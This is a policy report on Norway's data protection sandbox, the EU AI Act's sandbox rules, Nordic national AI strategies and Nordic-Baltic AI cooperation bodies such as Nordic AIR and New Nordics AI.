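The Data Protection Authority has used its enforcement powers. It banned Norway's pandemic contact-tracing app in 2020 and fined the dating app Grindr NOK 65 million in 2021. An appeal court upheld the fine in 2025. One official told Paul and Åm that before the sandbox, staff tried to keep their distance from people who asked for guidance. Stenstadvold and colleagues found that caseworkers who normally carry out inspections had difficulty adjusting to the sandbox's way of working.

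Paul and Åm worry less about participants being afraid to speak than about the authority becoming too accommodating. Officials who spend months solving a problem with a participant may lose some critical distance, or tone down their doubts in the public report to preserve trust. The NAV case shows some sign of this, as the authority came to treat data protection rules as obstacles that the government should remove.

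Guidance from Datatilsynet has a value no consultant can match because it shows how the body that enforces the law interprets it. Datatilsynet also gave unwelcome answers when it had to, as it did over PrevBOT. Its officials hoped that what they learned would help them ask better questions during inspections, but they had no examples yet.

On this evidence, an authority with the power to fine organisations can also guide those that come to it voluntarily and early. Most projects were still at the planning stage, and the officials said nothing "horrific" had come up. It would be much harder to guide a company that discovered in a workshop that a product it already sold was illegal. Datatilsynet's stated restraint lasts only as long as the project, so the company's lawyers might well advise it not to take part.

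### The EU AI Act and Norway's own law

According to the Centre for Science and Policy, Moltzau's sandbox work at the European AI Office included coordinating a subgroup of the AI Board, where member states are represented. In 2024 he wrote in the *Harvard Data Science Review* about the importance of involving academic researchers in AI sandboxes. One of the questions he took to Cambridge the following spring was how sandboxes could learn from the "global majority" and avoid repeating past exploitation through technology.

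The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. When Paul and Åm wrote in late 2025, the deadline was August 2026. They describe the Act as vague about how to design a sandbox. The Act leaves the details to an implementing act, a set of binding rules that the European Commission adopts.

| | Datatilsynet's sandbox | Sandboxes in the AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
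| Main subject | Data protection law | The AI Act, especially its rules for high-risk systems |
| Exemption from the law | None | None |
| Penalties during the project | No intention to take corrective action | No fines if participants follow the plan and act in good faith |
| Final report | Public | Public only if the participant and the authority agree |
| Personal data | Participants need an ordinary legal basis | Participants may reuse data for some projects in the public interest |

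The protection against fines is firmer under the AI Act because the law itself provides it. Paul and Åm relay a concern from earlier research about applying this protection to high-risk systems, which the Act regulates most strictly and which include many used in policing and public services. If developers can test these systems on real people without strict enforcement, the effect comes close to the exemption that the Act is supposed to rule out.

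The rule on personal data could help with the kind of problem NAV had. It lets participants develop certain systems, including ones meant to improve public services, with data collected for another purpose. The data has to stay in a protected environment, and nobody may use the processing to make decisions about the people concerned. Participants must also delete the data when they leave the sandbox, so an agency that wanted to retrain its model later would still need its own legal basis.

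Less openness is a loss, because a confidential report helps only the organisation that receives it. The Norwegian officials regarded publication as the main difference between their scheme and the European one.

Datatilsynet, Nkom and Digdir signed a cooperation agreement in 2025 for KI Norge's sandbox under the AI Act and drew up a plan for organising it. In March 2026 Datatilsynet said the sandbox was still being set up. Datatilsynet is keeping its own sandbox and expects the two to benefit from each other.

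The Norwegian AI law that will put the Act into effect has been through public consultation, according to Helsedirektoratet's *A Public AI Service for Health-Related Questions on Helsenorge*. Estep (2026) reported in *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* that the law was not in place at the beginning of August 2026, when most of the Act's rules were about to apply in the EU. Digi.no's *Norske bedrifter begår en farlig tankefeil om KI-loven* (2026), an opinion piece by an executive at Lumenova AI, gives 2027 as the year of adoption. In October, Funderud (2026) wrote in *Nye KI-regler* only that a ban on employers using AI to interpret their employees' emotions would come to Norway "soon", with exceptions. In the meantime, Norwegian organisations that use AI on personal data still have to follow the GDPR and can still ask Datatilsynet what that involves.

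## Nordic strategies compared and Nordic-Baltic cooperation

Norway was the fourth of the five Nordic countries to publish an AI strategy. Finland came first, in October 2017, and Iceland last, in 2021. The Faroe Islands, Greenland and Åland have no AI strategies of their own, according to *National AI strategies 2017-2023*, part of a paper by NordForsk, which funds joint Nordic research.

The table combines that overview with the fuller country descriptions in NordForsk's *Annex 2*. The ministries come from Tucker's *The future vision(s) of AI health in the Nordics* (2023). The Danish and Norwegian priorities come from *Status of AI in the Nordic Countries* (2023), a set of slides by Pettersen, NORA's chief executive. NordForsk gives no ministry or budget for Iceland.

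| Strategy | Ministry | Priorities | Funding | Updates by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017 | Economic Affairs and Employment | Competitive companies, public services, AI skills | EUR 100 million over four years for an AI business programme | Reports in 2018 and 2019, and a programme for companies in 2020 |
| Sweden, 2018 | Government Offices | Education, research, innovation and use, infrastructure | SEK 675 million in 2020 from Vinnova, the innovation agency | An AI commission, set up in December 2023 |
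| Denmark, 2019 | Finance; Industry, Business and Financial Affairs | Health, energy and utilities, agriculture, transport | EUR 9.2 million for 2019–2027, later cut to EUR 5 million | An evaluation planned |
| Norway, 2020 | Local Government and Modernisation | Health, the sea, public administration, energy, mobility | No total | No new strategy |
| Iceland, 2021 | – | Ethics, knowledge of the technology, security | – | – |

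Comparing the strategies can show which part of each government took charge and what it hoped for. Economic ministries led the work in Finland and shared the lead in Denmark, while the ministry for local government and digitalisation led it in Norway. Denmark and Norway chose sectors to prioritise, but Sweden's four priorities would suit almost any country.

The funding column is much less reliable because the amounts cover different things. The Danish figure covers the strategy's 24 initiatives, while the Swedish figure is one agency's spending on AI projects in a year. Denmark's 2019 budget also set aside EUR 39.5 million for research on new digital technologies and another EUR 26.8 million to help local and regional authorities adopt them.

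Some of the largest sums are not in the strategies, so anyone who judged these countries by their strategies would badly underestimate how much AI research they support. Pettersen's slides list the main research networks, including Sweden's WASP, which began three years before the Swedish strategy and will run until at least 2031. It has SEK 6 billion, of which the Wallenberg family is providing 4.9 billion. In Denmark, five foundations have given the Pioneer Centre for AI more than DKK 350 million over 13 years, roughly EUR 47 million.

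A published aim also doesn't show what happened next. The Swedish research institute RISE (2023) evaluated Sweden's strategy and called for clearer priorities among targets and a way to assess progress. Finland had at least one aim that outsiders could check, which was to spend 4 per cent of GDP on research and innovation by 2030. Most of the other aims, such as Denmark's wish to offer "world-class services", are so vague that it would be hard to show they had not been met.

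### Two academic comparisons

Tucker studied how the Danish, Finnish, Norwegian and Swedish strategies describe the future of AI in health care. He used the official English versions, and for Finland he chose the 2019 report over the 2017 original. For Sweden he added a long report by Vinnova because the government's document was closer to a summary. He marked every reference to health, sorted them by whether they concerned the present or the future, and grouped them into nine themes, such as regulation and public-private partnerships.

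All four governments presented the growth of AI in health care as inevitable, expected private companies to lead it, and justified it mainly on grounds of efficiency. Their shared vision did not include greater equality in health.

The four countries differed in smaller ways. The Danish government insisted that a doctor must always make the final decision on a diagnosis. In Finland, the ministry warned that too strict a reading of the GDPR could endanger other rights, including the right to health care. The Swedish documents put more weight on business growth and described a shortage of even anonymous medical data. Norway said the least about AI in health, and was the only one of the four that did not present it as an answer to wider problems such as an ageing population.

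Tucker saw a tension in how the governments described their role. They presented themselves as reacting to a technology they could not stop, but also as indispensable, since they write the rules and control the health registries. He argued that promises of more efficient care would push them to loosen the rules and open the registries, which would leave them with less control. He studied only what governments wrote, so he could not test this prediction. NAV's long wait for a clearer legal basis suggests that the pressure has not always worked quickly in Norway.

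In a second comparison, *Discursive framing and organizational venues*, af Malmborg and Trondal (2021) examined how far the European Commission had managed to coordinate AI policy in the Nordic countries. The EU had no AI law at the time, so the Commission relied on framing, or persuading governments to see an issue in a particular way. The researchers searched the web systematically, analysed policy documents and interviewed people with key roles.

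*Discursive framing and organizational venues* tested two hypotheses, according to Polcumpally's 2023 summary of the same title. The first was that national policymakers would take up the EU's ideas, and the second was that they would do so more fully where the state had more organisational capacity. The evidence supported both. Central EU ideas had entered Nordic policy documents, but how much each country adopted varied with its administration. Private companies had largely shaped Finland's policy.

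NordForsk describes the Nordic countries as developing their AI strategies on the EU's recommendation, but Finland and Sweden already had theirs when the European Commission first urged member states to write them in late 2018. The EU's influence is easier to see in Norway, where the ministry took its definition of AI and its seven ethical principles from the Commission's expert group.

Af Malmborg later made a stronger claim in his thesis. Nordic politicians often speak as if they had their own AI policy but have copied most of it, according to *Hardly any politicians ask critical questions about artificial intelligence*, a 2025 AlphaGalileo press release about the thesis. This is a fair description of Norway's principles but fits spending and organisation less well. He and Trondal had also earlier found real differences between the countries in how they put EU ideas into practice.

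### From the 2018 declaration to the Copenhagen forum

Nordic and Baltic ministers agreed to cooperate on AI before most of their countries had a strategy. Their 2018 declaration has seven points, which OECD's *Declaration on AI in the Nordic-baltic Region* (2025) lists in its database of AI policies:

- improve opportunities to develop skills;
- improve access to data;
- develop ethical and transparent guidelines, standards, principles and values;
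- develop standards for hardware and software that support privacy, security and trust;
- give AI a prominent role in European discussions of the digital single market;
- avoid unnecessary regulation;
- use the Nordic Council of Ministers, through which the Nordic governments cooperate, to coordinate policy.

The declaration is non-binding, and the OECD's entry on it lists no budget or results. The EU adopted the AI Act six years after the declaration, and much of the region's cooperation is now about how to comply with the Act.

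The next push came from Nordic Innovation, an organisation under the Nordic Council of Ministers that promotes business. In 2023 it brought together 23 experts to advise on how the region should work with ethical AI, according to its *Laying the foundation for a Nordic and Baltic AI Center*. The experts recommended a common Nordic strategy, a centre for responsible AI, cooperation on large language models, more teaching about AI and ethics, and a standard way to measure the environmental impact of AI.

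More than 100 leaders from government, business, research and foundations met in Copenhagen on 30 August 2024. The Nordic-Baltic High-Level Forum on AI Readiness' *AI Vision for the Nordic region* (2024) contains 21 proposals from the organisers, who included the Danish groups DI Digital and Digital Dogme. They wanted the region to lead the world in adopting AI at scale by 2030. The organisers alone were responsible for the proposals, so no government had committed itself to them, and the document has no budget.

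Several proposals were quite specific. Public bodies and financial companies would get a common template for introducing AI assistants lawfully, and countries would coordinate important tenders for AI services. Foreign IT specialists could come with their families for 90 days, with all the paperwork done in advance, in a scheme modelled on a Finnish pilot that drew 5,300 applications. The organisers also thought existing sandboxes had been too narrow, as Datatilsynet's is, and wanted several new ones where companies could test products.

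The organisers held up Norway as an example of ambition but misstated its target, which was for 80 per cent of public agencies to use AI by 2025. They wrote 80 per cent of public employees, which would be far harder to reach.

### Nordic AIR and New Nordics AI

Two partnerships followed in 2025, one for researchers and one mainly for companies and public bodies.

The research partnership Nordic AIR began on 26 February 2025, when the leaders of five national research centres signed a memorandum in Stockholm. Its members are NORA, WASP, the Pioneer Centre, the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence and Iceland's CADIA. They want to give academics a stronger common voice and offer politicians expert advice, according to the Pioneer Centre for AI's *National Academic AI Centers in the Nordics Formalize Collaboration* (2025). The announcement mentions no joint budget.

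The partnership's most visible activity, the Nordic AI Meet, is older than the partnership. NORA launched this conference for young researchers in 2021, and the Research Council of Norway has funded it since 2022. Denmark, Finland and Sweden have since taken turns hosting it. Aasland, Norway's research minister, welcomed Nordic AIR in her 2026 speech to NORA, but neither she nor the members have named a policy decision that it changed.

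The Nordic Council of Ministers is paying DKK 30 million over three years to establish New Nordics AI, which opened in Helsinki on 22 October 2025, according to Nordic Innovation's *New Nordic-Baltic AI center launched*. This funding averages more per year than KI Norge's 2026 budget, but the centre has to serve a whole region.

New Nordics AI's *Nordic-Baltic AI Center to catalyze rapid uptake of AI across the region* lists the centre's five founding members as AI Sweden, AI Finland, Digital Dogme, Iceland's Almannarómur and TEK Norge, and gives Stockholm as the main secretariat's location. Norway's member is TEK Norge rather than NORA or KI Norge, and KI Norge did not yet exist when the centre opened.

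The centre's first tasks included a network to help organisations follow the AI Act. In October 2025 the Nordic culture ministers agreed to fund a network on language models, led by New Nordics AI, according to Digital Watch's *Nordic ministers fund AI language model network*. This network is meant to protect smaller languages, which the Norwegian government has also been trying to do with its national models.

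In GRIP's interview *Turning Nordic-Baltic AI collaboration into action*, the centre's interim leaders said that by 2026 it had mapped the region's AI start-ups and the funding open to them. AI Sweden was mapping uses of AI in health care. The centre also planned a support hub for companies and public bodies, and was involved in a preliminary study of what a joint Nordic sandbox would need. These are useful preparations, but they do not yet show that anyone has adopted AI faster or more safely because of the centre.

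The centre's clearest achievement so far is its expansion to Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which became partners on 6 November 2026 at another high-level forum in Copenhagen. Šimonytė (2026) reports in *Latvia joins Nordic-Baltic AI cooperation network* that Latvia's national AI centre signed a three-year agreement in October covering the AI Act, regional languages, use in business, and digital skills. The forum produced 14 new recommendations, including wider use of validated AI in health care and easier cross-border business for AI companies. The organisers of the 2024 forum have thus got at least two of their three flagship proposals, the centre and a repeat of the forum. The third was a hub for evidence on AI skills.

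On the same day, the region's digital ministers said in a joint statement that their countries depended too heavily on a few suppliers of critical digital services. Norway will chair their cooperation in 2027 and make the safety of the most advanced AI models its main priority, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The 2018 declaration did not include this priority. It matches the Norwegian government's plan to fund AI safety work at KI Norge, which could supply some of the expertise Norway will need as chair.

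### A common strategy or separate ones

The experts argued for a common strategy on the grounds that five countries working separately miss chances to combine their strengths. Nordic Innovation's *Urgent call for Nordic collaboration on ethical AI and data management* argues that one strategy would pool money and expertise and make it easier to align with EU rules.

Olivia Rekman, an adviser at Nordic Innovation, also argued in Nordic Labour Journal's *Develop a Nordic AI strategy or get overtaken by multinationals* that companies such as Microsoft would set the agenda if the Nordic countries did not educate their workforce. Microsoft was about to invest some EUR 3 billion in Sweden, with no corresponding government spending. But pooling budgets would hardly close that gap, since the new centre's whole grant is about EUR 4 million.

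The case for separate strategies is that each country controls its own budget and laws. For example, Finland allows the use of health data for innovation, while the other Nordic countries allow it only for research, according to Nordic Labour Journal. A common policy on health data would therefore require several parliaments to change their laws. Af Malmborg and Trondal similarly found that even shared EU ideas led to different policies once national administrations took them up.

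Cecilia Leveaux, a senior adviser at the Nordic Council of Ministers, said in GRIP's *New Nordics AI brings innovation to the Nordic-Baltic AI cooperation* that the countries' AI ecosystems were "quite different". The New Nordics AI centre was meant to build on them instead of inventing something new. In *Draft conclusions*, from a 2023 conference in Oslo, Lidegaard and Daehlen (2023) found that the Nordic countries had clear and distinct positions but thought the pressing need was for a stronger European position.

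EU law and national budgets would leave little to decide in a common strategy. Joint work on particular problems looks more promising. Gísli Ragnar Guðmundsson, one of the centre's interim leaders, gave the example that if the Swedish tax authority builds an AI system that works, it may well work in Iceland too. Sharing systems this way requires agencies to know about each other's projects and be willing to share them, which Norway has struggled to arrange even among its own agencies.

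### Moltzau on other countries

Moltzau's argument for a national unit to share experience and algorithms would extend naturally to the whole region, but there is no record of him making that case. He appears to have published no signed articles on Nordic cooperation outside his blog. The foreign models he cited in his 2023 submission were British and American. NORA started the Nordic AI Meet and joined Nordic AIR, but his profile at the Centre for Science and Policy lists no role in either.

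Moltzau's documented interest in learning from abroad extends beyond the Nordic region. He has asked how sandboxes could learn from the global majority, and the Centre for Science and Policy records that he also brought to Cambridge the question of how sandboxes relate to other AI policies in different states. His most direct link to Nordic cooperation may be his work in Brussels on the European Commission's draft of the detailed rules for AI sandboxes, which he co-wrote, according to his profile. A joint Nordic sandbox under the AI Act would have to follow the final version of those rules.
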